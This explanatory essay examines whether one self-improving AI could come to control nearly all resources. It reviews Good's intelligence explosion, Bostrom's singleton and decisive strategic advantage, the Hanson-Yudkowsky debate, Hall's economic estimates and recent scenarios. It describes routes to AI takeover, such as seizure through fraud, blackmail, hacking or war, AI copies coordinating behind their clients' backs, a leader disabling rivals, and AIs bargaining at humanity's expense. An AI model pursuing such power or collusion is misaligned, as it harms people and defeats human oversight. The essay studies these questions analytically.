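# Could One Self-Improving AI Come to Control Nearly All Resources? The Argument and the Objection from an Economy of AIs

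## What it would mean for one AI to control nearly all resources

Writers on advanced AI disagree about who would hold power once AIs can do most of the work of improving AI. Some think one AI could pull so far ahead that it ends up controlling nearly all of the world's resources. Others expect many AIs to trade and compete with one another, much as firms do now, without any of them gaining that much control.

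Whether one AI could control nearly all resources affects what people should worry about. If one could, its goals would determine the future. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts takeover scenarios by their assumptions, even suggests that getting those goals right might then be the only problem that matters. Otherwise, any one AI's goals are an influence among many, and the future depends on how the agents deal with each other: what bargains they keep, who enforces them, and whether humans still have anything to sell. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of notes for an online reading group, notes that forecasting a world of many powers also requires knowing how agents interact.

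### Good's argument and the debate after it

The idea of a runaway machine goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) described a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could do the same. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

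In what most writers now call recursive self-improvement, an AI helps to build a better AI, which then does the same. The term applies whether the AI edits itself or designs a separate successor. The AI need not do all the work, and human engineers might do most of it at first and less later.

Good's argument compares machines with people. Even if every step holds, it doesn't settle whether the intelligence explosion would happen inside one machine or in many laboratories at once, and most of the later dispute is about that question.

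The main texts are few. Good's paper is usually dated 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), then early in his career, was already using the word "singleton" on a mailing list to mean a world with a single power at the top. The economist Robin Hanson wrote the first version of a sceptical essay on such forecasts in September 1999. In the revised version, *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (2001) argued that futurists underrate how much each part of an economy depends on the rest. Bostrom (2005) defined "singleton" properly in *What is a Singleton?*, which a journal printed in 2006. In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected a single self-improving system to win, debated the question in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this argument has continued, they held a live rematch at the trading firm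 Jane Street Capital in June 2011. The posts became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014.

### Local and global takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Guesses about its length run from hours to decades. Speed matters here mainly because faster growth turns the same lead in months into a larger lead in capability. Take a project six months ahead of its nearest rival on the same path. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

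Where the takeoff happens matters at least as much. In a local takeoff, one system or project takes off while the rest of the world stays far behind. Hanson described this early on as a "local singularity," in which a small group makes advances that help it make further advances, quickly and quietly enough to take over before anyone stops it.

In a global takeoff, many AIs advance together. In his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky sketched Hanson's view of this as he understood it, and warned that he might have it wrong. A large and varied population of AIs trade knowledge and even skills. Each is strong in its own line of work, but none is more competent overall than a person. Improvement comes from the whole economy of AIs, and no single AI could produce it alone. Growth compounds as it does in the modern economy, but with a much shorter doubling time. Existing people and companies get some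 of the benefit as trading partners, though perhaps a shrinking share of the total.

A global takeoff could be very fast. If the world economy doubled every month, its firms and countries might still grow at roughly the same rate. Rapid progress in AI is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that one AI will come to control nearly all resources. We would also need a reason to think that the progress would stay in one place.

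### Singletons and their alternative

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, but it could also be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a strong enough set of norms. Bostrom imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check on each other well enough, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads to everyone. Bostrom counts the code as a singleton if it is detailed enough to coordinate the whole of world society. An ordinary world government would not be a singleton if there were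 independent space colonies within reach of Earth. The examples that do qualify can all solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race.

A singleton could also contain many independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might not even be noticeable if it only enforced a few background conditions, such as basic security. Yudkowsky made a similar point against Hanson in 2008, arguing that a mind more powerful than any other can still be friendly if it does not kill people or order them about.

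Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind. This claim is weak enough that someone who expects a world federation in three hundred years can agree with it and still find it absurd that one AI would take everything.

A decisive strategic advantage, also Bostrom's term, is a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a technology gives its owner this advantage depends on the opposition. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might be nowhere near enough today. The holder may also choose not to use the advantage, so it could lead to a singleton but is not itself one.

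It is hard to judge whether even historical advantages were decisive. In a reading-group discussion opened by *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one reader proposed Cortés and Pizarro as examples, since each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease and local rebels were responsible for much of that success. A later commenter replied that an AI could also work through human factions, so the rebels' role does little to weaken the comparison. The group then discussed the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s. One reader thought the United States could have used it to dominate the world. Another doubted that losing a few cities would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had already survived losing a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany. Nobody in either argument disputed who had the better weapons, only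 whether those weapons were enough to make the advantage decisive.

The alternative to a singleton is a multipolar outcome, a lasting situation in which several powerful agents exist and none controls the rest. It can be very unequal or violent. If one AI has half of the world's output and a hundred others share the rest, the world is still multipolar as long as the first AI cannot control the others.

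The word "lasting" matters because the change to a singleton may be irreversible. *Paths to singleton* classes the present world as multipolar but potentially unstable. It assumes that many powers can collapse into one but that the reverse cannot happen, because a singleton would have both the motive and the means to stop any rival from rising. Bostrom is more guarded, and says only that a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies became good enough. If the assumption is even roughly right, a multipolar world can last only if no singleton ever forms.

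Whether a takeoff is local or global does not fully determine which of these two outcomes follows. The winner of a local takeoff might leave its rivals alone, and the many winners of a global one might later agree to a common authority.

### What "control" can mean

People who talk about one AI controlling the world's resources may have any of these in mind:

- A dominant share of output. The AI, or the firm that runs it, produces most of what the world produces.
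- Legal ownership. Most land, machines and shares are in its name, or in the name of whoever owns it.
- Physical power to decide how matter and energy are used, whatever the law says and whoever does the producing.

A company could dominate the economy without taking control of the government. In the opening post of the 2008 debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves its own tools in secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. UberTool takes over by gaining market share, while customers still pay for the goods and the courts and police operate as before.

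A team that starts small would find it hard to gain a dominant share of the world's resources. Commenters on KatjaGrace's post discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. Its output would rise to about $10 trillion a year, when the world was producing roughly $80 trillion. He noted that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Another reader thought the team would not need half of world output, since controlling the major armies would be enough and would take far less.

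Output can also understate an AI's power. The same reader observed that economic statistics count only what people trade. Someone who became 10,000 times better at building houses, and built one for himself, would barely show up in them. A self-improving AI that spent all its effort on itself could become very powerful while its sales stayed small.

Ownership depends on somebody's willingness to enforce it. Christiano thought a firm with economic dominance was considerably more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing other people's. An AI could also have control without ownership. With no legal title to anything, it could run every factory on behalf of owners who no longer understand its decisions and could not reverse them if they did. A mild singleton would look roughly like a state that has supreme power over a territory where private citizens own most things.

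An AI needs physical power for its goals to determine the future. Controlling a huge share of economic output or owning a lot of company stock might help it gain that power, but a government with an army could still overpower an AI that had either.

### Three routes to control

An AI could come to control nearly all resources by growing faster than everyone else, by seizing what others have, or by combining with its rivals. *Paths to singleton* discusses versions of all three.

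One project could come to control nearly all resources through growth alone, without committing a crime or harming anyone. Suppose it starts with 1 percent of world output and doubles every year, while the rest of the world grows at 3 percent. It passes half of the total after about seven years and 99 percent after about fourteen, and everyone else is richer than when it began. The difficulty is the assumption that such a gap in growth rates could last. It could not if diffusion is quick, meaning the spread of know-how from a leader to others by sale, publication, copying, theft or independent discovery. This route therefore depends on whether an early lead grows or closes.

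Seizure includes fraud, blackmail, rewriting the law and breaking into computers, as well as open war. An AI that took over poorly defended machines could use them to improve itself and then attack better-defended ones. It would have to weigh what it could take against what it would lose by fighting, including trade and the chance to use its effort elsewhere. One of the main points in dispute is whether a far stronger AI would find seizure worthwhile.

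The least familiar route is combination, in which two AIs might sign a treaty or go further and merge their goals. *Paths to singleton* describes two AIs, the weaker of which holds 30 percent of their joint resources. Instead of fighting, the stronger one alters itself so that it wants to spend some share of those resources, between zero and 30 percent, on what the weaker one cared about. If this happens often enough, the result is a singleton formed without conquest. For people outside the bargain, the outcome could differ little from conquest. The question for this route is whether rival AIs would restrain a leader or join it.

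An actual takeover would probably mix these. The reading group's example was the Italian mafia, which ran legitimate businesses, controlled part of the police and broke up coordination among the rest.

### What counts as one AI

A commercial AI model commonly runs as thousands of copies at once, which makes "one AI" an awkward phrase. Bostrom partly addressed this in 1998, writing that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind" and might contain many independent minds. By that standard, a thousand copies count as one agent for this question if they reliably act as a single decision-maker would.

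*Paths to singleton* simply assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough for an observer to treat them as one. That may be a fair simplification, but having the same goals is a much stricter condition than being the same model. Suppose 10,000 firms each rent a copy of one model, and each copy works faithfully to beat the other firms. The copies are competitors even though their code is identical. If they instead shared information without their clients' knowledge to serve a common aim, they would be one AI. A usable test is whether a copy would hand over its resources, or accept being switched off, whenever that served the common aim.

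AIs that share code can still differ in what they know. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that two AIs with identical source code that had learned separately would have developed their concepts independently, and might struggle to share what they knew without a language designed for it. Copies of one trained model start with far more in common, but each can still learn things while working that the others don't know.

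## The case that one self-improving AI could take nearly everything

In the 2008 debate the two sides had trouble agreeing even on what the argument was. Yudkowsky, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, objected to Hanson's habit of putting self-improving AI in one class with farming and industry, as though it were the next in a series of economic speed-ups. Hanson, for his part, had asked Yudkowsky to show why a single AI would suddenly become superpowerful. When no answer came, he wrote one himself in a post called *AI Go Foom*. It goes roughly like this:

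1. A machine can rewrite all of its own code and redesign its hardware. People mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts.
2. A mind that works on improving itself, and has no fixed limit on its capacity, can probably keep going indefinitely. It improves slowly while it is dumb and faster as it gets smarter, so its growth rate must exceed that of a human brain.
3. Whatever grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts. If the difference is large enough, one computer could go in a few days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

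None of these steps involves a second AI. If two projects both have AIs that can rewrite themselves, we can't tell which will win, or whether either will, by comparing them with a human brain.

Yudkowsky replied, in a comment he admitted was rushed, that an AI that puts much of its effort into becoming a better designer will stay at roughly the same level if it is below some threshold, and will improve explosively ("FOOM") if it is above it. In Hanson's summary, the AI speeds up steadily from a slow start, whereas Yudkowsky thought it could make almost no progress for years until one more improvement took it past the threshold.

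### Why feedback might produce a threshold

Yudkowsky uses "optimisation process" to mean anything that finds rare good designs among a huge number of bad ones. If you jumble the parts of a car at random, for example, you will almost never get something that travels. Human engineers find good designs by thinking, and natural selection finds them by trial and error.

Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than the cycle of mutation and reproduction that made them, but cats don't make natural selection work any better. A few of its products, such as sex, did change how selection operates, and Yudkowsky notes that biologists organise whole histories of life around them. Human science is similar. Each discovery makes others easier, so technology accelerates, but the brains making the discoveries have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. Whoever first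 worked out Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, couldn't rewrite their own brain to follow it.

A self-improving AI would improve its own ability to make improvements. Yudkowsky illustrates the effect with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the wheelbarrow moves at constant speed, the distance it has covered grows linearly with time, but if its speed is proportional to the distance already covered, that distance grows exponentially.

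*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains the threshold with a model borrowed from nuclear reactors. The wheelbarrow doesn't show this threshold because it accelerates however weak the feedback is. Let k be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. One initial unit then leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ + … units. With k at 0.5 the total approaches 2, and with k at 0.9 it approaches 10. Once k reaches 1, the total has no limit. When k is near 1, a small change can therefore determine whether an AI's improvement stalls or continues.

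An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, is an example of stalling. It can compile its own source code and become faster, but the faster compiler still produces the same output, so compiling itself again gains nothing. Yudkowsky's other example is Eurisko, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb but eventually stopped making progress.

In the reactor comparison, whether growth continues is also separate from how fast it happens. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* therefore looks at how soon an AI could reinvest its gains,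 which would take much less time by rewriting software than by building a chip factory. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this "generation time" as a neglected and pivotal part of the mathematics.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had added a middle case between flat and explosive growth. If k is only slightly above 1, the result is steady exponential growth driven by the economy as a whole, which is roughly the global takeoff he took Hanson to expect. Put this way, the two men disagree about how large the returns are and whether one system can collect them by itself.

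### The evidence from evolution and history

Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns is human evolution. He argued that natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on our ancestors and did not need exponentially more time for each step in intelligence. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This was his answer to the objection that each equal step could require exponentially more redesign, so that even a very clever AI would soon improve only very slowly. The evolutionary record is some evidence against a steep rise in difficulty below the human level. It is much weaker evidence about higher levels, which natural selection has not reached, and Yudkowsky himself called this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified."

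Hanson reasoned that if changes to the optimiser matter most, the largest past jumps in growth should coincide with them. But the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, whereas on Yudkowsky's account the arrival of humans should have raised them by far the most. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Hanson also pointed out that an AI could have full power to rewrite itself and still lack the wisdom to make useful changes.

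Yudkowsky replied that growth in population or output is the wrong thing to measure. A new kind of wolf might be 20 percent better at hunting but use 10 percent more energy, and there could then be fewer wolves. He cared about how fast better designs appear, which may leave little trace in the fossil record or in grain harvests. The wolf example is fair, but the reply also weakens his own case. Hanson asked why we should worry that a future change to the optimiser will cause a speed-up if such changes didn't cause past speed-ups.

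I think Hanson's last question is the harder one to answer from history.

 History offers no example of an optimiser that could redesign itself freely, so neither side can test the claim directly.

### Three technology landscapes

An explosion could still happen in many projects at once. In an exchange with Hanson in late November 2008, Yudkowsky set out three ways that technology might be arranged, which differ in what sharing can achieve:

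- **Smooth.** Progress is gradual enough that nobody takes everything, even if the participants keep their discoveries to themselves.
- **Steep.** If the participants keep their discoveries secret, one of them pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates the rest. If they share, the leader controls only a small fraction of the progress and can't dominate.
- **Cliffs.** Some single discoveries are worth so much, or are so hard to share, that sharing doesn't prevent a winner. The participants might trade everything they know up to some date, and one of them could still make the next discovery and gain the option of taking over the world.

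Hanson had warned that people can turn any new technology into a total war by expecting others to treat it as one. Yudkowsky thought this self-fulfilling prophecy was possible only in the steep landscape, where the outcome depends on whether people share. He put nanotechnology (manufacturing at the molecular scale) in that landscape, but said AI naturally belonged among the cliffs.

He gave little argument for this in the exchange, but one follows from the threshold. If ten projects have pooled all their methods and are all just below k = 1, the project that finds the next improvement begins to grow explosively while the other nine stay below the threshold. It could also leave the pool, keep reading what the others publish, and keep its own discoveries secret.

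In 2013 Yudkowsky compared this to the way early humans pulled away from chimpanzees. Improvements in human genes never reached the chimpanzees, so they couldn't catch up the way a poor country can by importing technology. AIs built on very different designs might be similarly unable to use one another's improvements. If returns were extreme enough, compatibility would hardly matter. A trick that led to superintelligence in five seconds would produce one winner, because the runner-up is unlikely to find it in the same five seconds. Yudkowsky gave this as an extreme example that he didn't himself believe.

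Hanson replied in 2008 that claiming AI would be far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology requires a very good additional argument, which he had not yet seen. In a remark that KatjaGrace quotes, he adds that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference, and that getting many details right mattered more. His experience ended around 1994 and can't rule out a sudden jump in capability that nobody had yet reached, but it counts against assuming there is one.

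Yudkowsky later moved partway towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their authors shared algorithms, and this persuaded him that a world of many AIs advancing together was "not completely unthinkable". He still expected one winner, mostly because he expected the returns to be large.

### How a lead becomes a decisive advantage

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) depends more on how the length of the takeoff compares with the gap between the leading project and the next one than on a single discovery. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

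To gauge the typical gap between a leader and its nearest rival, Bostrom looked at six technologies that mattered to the rival superpowers. The second superpower lagged the first by about one month in human spaceflight, four months in both satellites and long-range missiles, 36 in the fusion bomb, 49 in the fission bomb and 60 in missiles with several separately aimed warheads. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one.

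Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still have very different capabilities. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and one project has a six-month lead. Each project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve, but the follower, which started in month six, doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen. The leader could use those three months to disable its rival.

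The example assumes that the follower gains nothing from the leader in the meantime. Bostrom gives some reasons to think an AI would be good at keeping its advantage. Its parts need not have interests of their own, so it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe or hire away. A follower that is too far behind may also be unable to use what it steals. But these reasons apply mainly once the AI runs the project, and people can leak secrets until then. KatjaGrace argued that if most of the AI's improvement in the months before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is probably improving at a similar pace.

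### Why an AI might use the advantage

When only the United States had nuclear weapons, Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who favoured using or threatening a first strike to preserve that monopoly. The US government did neither, and Bostrom asks whether the constraints that can hold back a human organisation would also hold back an AI.

People value extra resources less as they get more of them, so few would stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, and a state would not risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of having ten times as much. An agent that valued every unit of resources equally would be indifferent to both bets, since the average outcome is what it started with, and would accept either if the odds were slightly better. People also follow rules against certain acts whatever the payoff, and they hesitate to do irreversible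 things when they can't foresee the result. An AI might have no such rules and might foresee the result more clearly.

Conspirators must also worry about each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power, thirty-five of the sixty can push out the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five can then push out the remaining fifteen. Anyone who joins could be pushed out later, so each of the hundred has a reason to leave the existing order alone. A single unified agent wouldn't have this problem, but many AI copies would avoid it only if they shared one aim.

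The last restraint is the harm that seizing power would cause. A nuclear war for world domination would have been terrible even for the side that won. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. Seizing power would then be much more tempting, for people as well as for AIs.

This shows that an AI could lack the usual restraints, but whether it does depends on what its makers train it to want. Yudkowsky also assumes an AI with no regard for the other party when he argues that it would gain far more by taking over than by trading.

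### Possible at every step, certain at none

In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) examines four arguments, drawn largely from Bostrom, that a single AI would become dominant. Wu finds something plausible in each but denies that any makes the outcome certain.

An AI with a decisive advantage might use it to take control, although an AI with several goals might find that another course serves them better overall. An AI project could be more efficient than a human organisation and reach superintelligence first, but that need not give it a decisive advantage over rivals that are only slightly weaker or that it doesn't know about. Secrecy could stop rivals from copying the leader, but they could still make the same discoveries themselves, especially if the leader runs into diminishing returns. A scientific breakthrough also takes time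 to turn into power. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb didn't explode until July 1945. Wu argues that rivals can use such an interval to develop a defence, which usually takes less time than developing the means to dominate.

Bostrom never claimed certainty, so much of this criticism is compatible with his position, but it does affect how confident anyone should be. Someone who gave each of four independent steps an 80 percent chance should give all four together only about 41 percent. The steps here aren't independent, however, because a very fast takeoff would make it more likely both that the leader gains a decisive advantage and that its rivals have no time to respond. Wu's point about defence is the most substantial, because defence would help rivals even if the leader were well ahead, but Wu supports it with little more than the nuclear case.

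Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines a decisive strategic advantage more strictly, as having an effective answer to every move an opponent could make. Many prediction problems become exponentially harder as the number of variables rises, so a leader with somewhat more computing power could predict only slightly further ahead than its rivals. It might need orders of magnitude more computing power to gain a decisive advantage. Takahashi still allows that one agent could gain a temporary lead by luck and make it permanent before the others caught up.

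The case also doesn't strictly require a fast takeoff. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that one project could get far enough ahead even during slower growth. It concedes that this didn't happen in the Industrial Revolution, when there were always at least a few leading nations keeping each other in check.

### The case since 2025

Yudkowsky now makes a broader claim. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. This conclusion doesn't depend on one AI outrunning all the others, since people could also lose control to several AIs. MIRI still includes self-improvement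 in its reasoning, but it also stresses that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. According to a review in Lawfare, the questions the book leaves unsettled include whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes the feedback loop at an American company. Large numbers of AI copies take over the work of its research staff, while a Chinese competitor steals a model and stays close behind. In one of the two endings, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal at humanity's expense. The scenario includes an intelligence explosion, but no single AI gets so far ahead that it doesn't need a deal.

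Kokotajlo also has a more ordinary account than Yudkowsky of how an AI would gain physical power. In 2013 Yudkowsky imagined an AI emailing DNA sequences to laboratories and using the resulting proteins to build molecular machines. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo describes superintelligent AIs converting car factories to make robots, perhaps with unskilled workers following instructions over their phones, and creating a robot economy within months. This requires no new kind of manufacturing, but a great many people would have to help, or at least not interfere.

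Others apply the same reasoning to governments and companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine" and divides it into three steps. First, AI that automates AI research gives its owner a lead that nobody can close. Second, the owner turns the lead into military technology, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, huge drone swarms, or missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Third, the owner uses or threatens force to shut down every other AI programme. One of the paper's main sources is *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, which predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and urges democracies to get it first.

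Under the doctrine, the winner would also have armies, territory and money, which a newly built AI would lack. The doctrine assumes that the operators will keep control of their superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues note that this assumption distinguishes it from the view that humanity will lose control and probably die out. The assumption also removes much of Bostrom's argument for why the winner would use its advantage, because people who still give the orders may fear losing what they have, distrust one another and refuse to start a war. Part of his argument would still apply, since a government that could disarm its rivals without bloodshed would have less reason to hold back.

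## The objection that AIs would depend on one another as firms do

The argument for a single winner usually assumes an AI that can keep improving while the rest of the world contributes very little. Hanson thought this would be a strange way for anything to improve. *Dreams of Autarky* lists this "local singularity" with five other futurist dreams: space colonies, small factories that could make anything, software with human common sense, digital identities that nobody could link together, and private systems of law. He thought all six involved autarky, or self-sufficiency, in which a small part of the world makes what it needs and trades for very little.

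Hanson suspected that futurists still pictured the future in self-sufficient units out of old habit, since for most of history people lived in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. But people became rich by giving up self-sufficiency. A factory now buys parts from factories in distant countries, which buy their materials from somewhere else. The gains from specialisation far exceed the seemingly extravagant transport costs, partly because specialists who work close together get better at their specialty.

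New ideas depend on the wider economy too. Chips get harder to design as they get smaller, and the industry can keep shrinking them because a richer world can spend more on the problem. When regions had little contact with one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

A local singularity would need a technology free of this dependence. Progress in it would have to come only from earlier progress in the same technology, so that a small group could keep producing advances at will. That progress would also have to be enough to let the group take over the world without help from other fields. Hanson wrote that no such technology had yet appeared.

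Hanson's figures for manufacturing illustrate how little one breakthrough may achieve by itself. Manufacturing took about 15 percent of economic output at the time, and its physical equipment took about 5 percent. Control over individual atoms would directly lower only the cost of the equipment. Lowering the other costs would also require automating the whole production process, including quality control, waste handling and recovery from errors. AI is a harder case for his argument than nanotechnology, because a sufficiently general AI might do all of those jobs.

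Hanson granted that autarky was physically possible but doubted that people would choose it, because small groups that trade would stay far more capable than those that don't. This reasoning is weaker for a group large enough to have its own division of labour, since it loses less when it stops trading. An AI that can run many copies of itself could become such a group without hiring anyone.

### Hanson's version in The Age of Em

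Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of human brains copied into computers. In a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he describes a scenario in which a small team has one AI and resources that are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big improvement in the AI's overall design, which helps the team find several more. Within days or months, the team is better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources, innovating, or some mixture of the two.

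The rest of the world in this scenario includes other AIs, which are also innovating and guarding against theft. The team can beat them only if a very powerful set of design ideas remains undiscovered, and the team finds it first and keeps it secret for long enough. Hanson compares the scenario to a comic-book plot about a super-villain.

He briefly gives fifteen reasons for doubt, several of them about where progress comes from. He repeats his view that architecture makes only a modest difference, and adds that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware. He also says that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks humans beat the other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may have a threshold of its own. Once members of a species can copy one another well enough,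 knowledge accumulates and the population takes off, even if individual brains are only slightly better than before.

A reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the works Hanson cites are much weaker than his confident one-line claims. Muehlhauser agreed, though he rates Hanson among the best-informed critics of a local explosion. The claim about architecture also looks weaker now. The transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and its contemporaries, made a very large difference, but researchers at Google published it in 2017, so competitors could use it as well. Hanson's point about hardware also creates a problem for his side. If hardware drives progress, a company that owns a large share of the world's computers is in a good position, even if a small team with a clever idea is not.

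### Why a stronger AI might still trade

Even an AI that was better than everyone else at producing everything could gain from trading with them, according to the economic principle of comparative advantage. Both parties can gain if they differ in how much of one good they must give up to make another.

Suppose two AIs both need computer programs and chip designs. In a day, the strong AI can write 20 programs or produce 10 designs, and the weak AI can write 2 programs or produce 4 designs. In the time it takes to produce one design, the strong AI could write two programs, but the weak AI could write only half a program. At first each AI divides its day equally between the two tasks. Then the strong AI agrees to give the weak AI two programs a day in exchange for two designs, and the weak AI stops writing programs.

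| | Programs per day | Designs per day |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI alone | 10 | 5 |
| Strong AI with trade | 12 | 5 |
| Weak AI alone | 1 | 2 |
| Weak AI with trade | 2 | 2 |

The strong AI now spends 30 percent of its day on three designs and the rest on 14 programs, two of which it gives to the other AI. Both AIs end up with more programs and as many designs as before.

If the strong AI becomes a thousand times more productive at both tasks and the weak one doesn't change, the same swap still gains the strong AI two programs a day. But the strong AI can now write 10,000 programs in half a day, so the gain is 0.02 percent. The effort of negotiating, or of checking the weak AI's designs for errors, could easily cancel that. Comparative advantage also doesn't limit how much the strong AI owns. The strong AI could hold nearly all the world's resources and still buy a few designs. It might also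 do better by seizing the weak AI's computers than by trading with the weak AI.

So the principle supports the modest claim that a stronger AI would usually have something to gain from trade. Whether it could do without trade depends on how much it would lose by stopping.

### Hall's accountant

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, estimated that loss in a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence. He explained the estimate the following February in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*. Hall treated the AI as an investor that must decide where its resources will earn the best return.

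Hall first estimated how much each existing researcher contributed to progress in AI. About 1 percent of Americans were scientists or engineers, and about 1 percent of those were in fields related to cognitive science, or roughly 30,000 people. Hall supposed that together they improved AI at the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend of exponential improvement in computer chips. His numbers fit a continuous growth rate of about 0.6 a year, which multiplies capability by about 1.8 annually. Each person then contributes 0.6 divided by 30,000, or 0.00002.

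Hall assumed the AI had the research ability of one human. If it worked only on improving itself, it would improve by about 0.002 percent a year and need tens of thousands of years to double its ability. If it took a job as an accountant and spent its salary on new hardware every year, it would improve by about 80 percent a year, because it would be buying the results of everyone else's research.

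A working AI would also have expenses, and Hall guessed that it could reinvest about 10 percent of its resources. He notes that his conclusion holds even if the AI reinvests everything and the field needs only 1 percent as many researchers to keep up its pace. Each of those 300 researchers would then contribute 0.2 percent a year, still far less than 80 percent.

Hall argues that an AI that kept buying upgrades would do better to go on trading even after it became large, because its suppliers would grow too. On his figures, an AI improving at the pace of Moore's law would do the work of 30,000 people after about 17 years, enough to match by its own efforts the industry as it was at the start. But once a human-level AI costs less than a person, firms will also use AIs to design chips and software, and the number of minds doing research will rise as fast as hardware gets cheaper. After the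 same 17 years, the AI's suppliers would do the work of 900 million people. Hall compares this to buying chips from Intel. Even if you get better at making your own, buying stays the better choice because Intel gets better too. An AI that insisted on improving itself alone would fall further and further behind the market.

The break-even point keeps receding only if the AI grows no faster than its suppliers. At equal rates, the gap stays at 30,000 to one. If the AI found a way to grow at a rate of 0.9 a year while the industry grew at 0.6, it would close the gap in about 34 years.

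Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, had already argued for a community of AIs on other grounds. He thought individual minds tend to get stuck in their ways, but science as a whole has no obvious ceiling because somebody else eventually tries a different approach. He used this to answer researchers who dismissed unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy". He concluded that such improvement could begin only once there were many AIs at the level of research scientists, which would make any takeoff slower than some people feared. But he also wrote that anyone who can build a human-level machine can build one that emulates the scientific community, and such a community could have a single owner.

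### Five billion researchers in ten years

Hall argued against solitary self-improvement but still expected fast progress. He imagined that the 30,000 researchers create an AI able to do their jobs, start 30,000 copies of it, and resign. The money for their salaries then goes to renting computers for the AIs. Hardware gets cheaper at the rate of Moore's law, and Hall assumed that the AIs' software improves at about the same rate, so the total growth rate is double that of hardware alone. After ten years, the 30,000 AIs are equivalent to about 5 billion human researchers.

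The arithmetic is right. Going from 30,000 to 5 billion researchers is an increase by a factor of about 167,000, or about 3.3 every year for ten years. Doubling the rate of 0.6 gives the same result. Hall loosely describes this as growth of approximately 300 percent a year, but a factor of 3.3 is an increase of 230 percent. Growth of 300 percent would multiply the total by four each year and produce more than 31 billion researchers after ten years.

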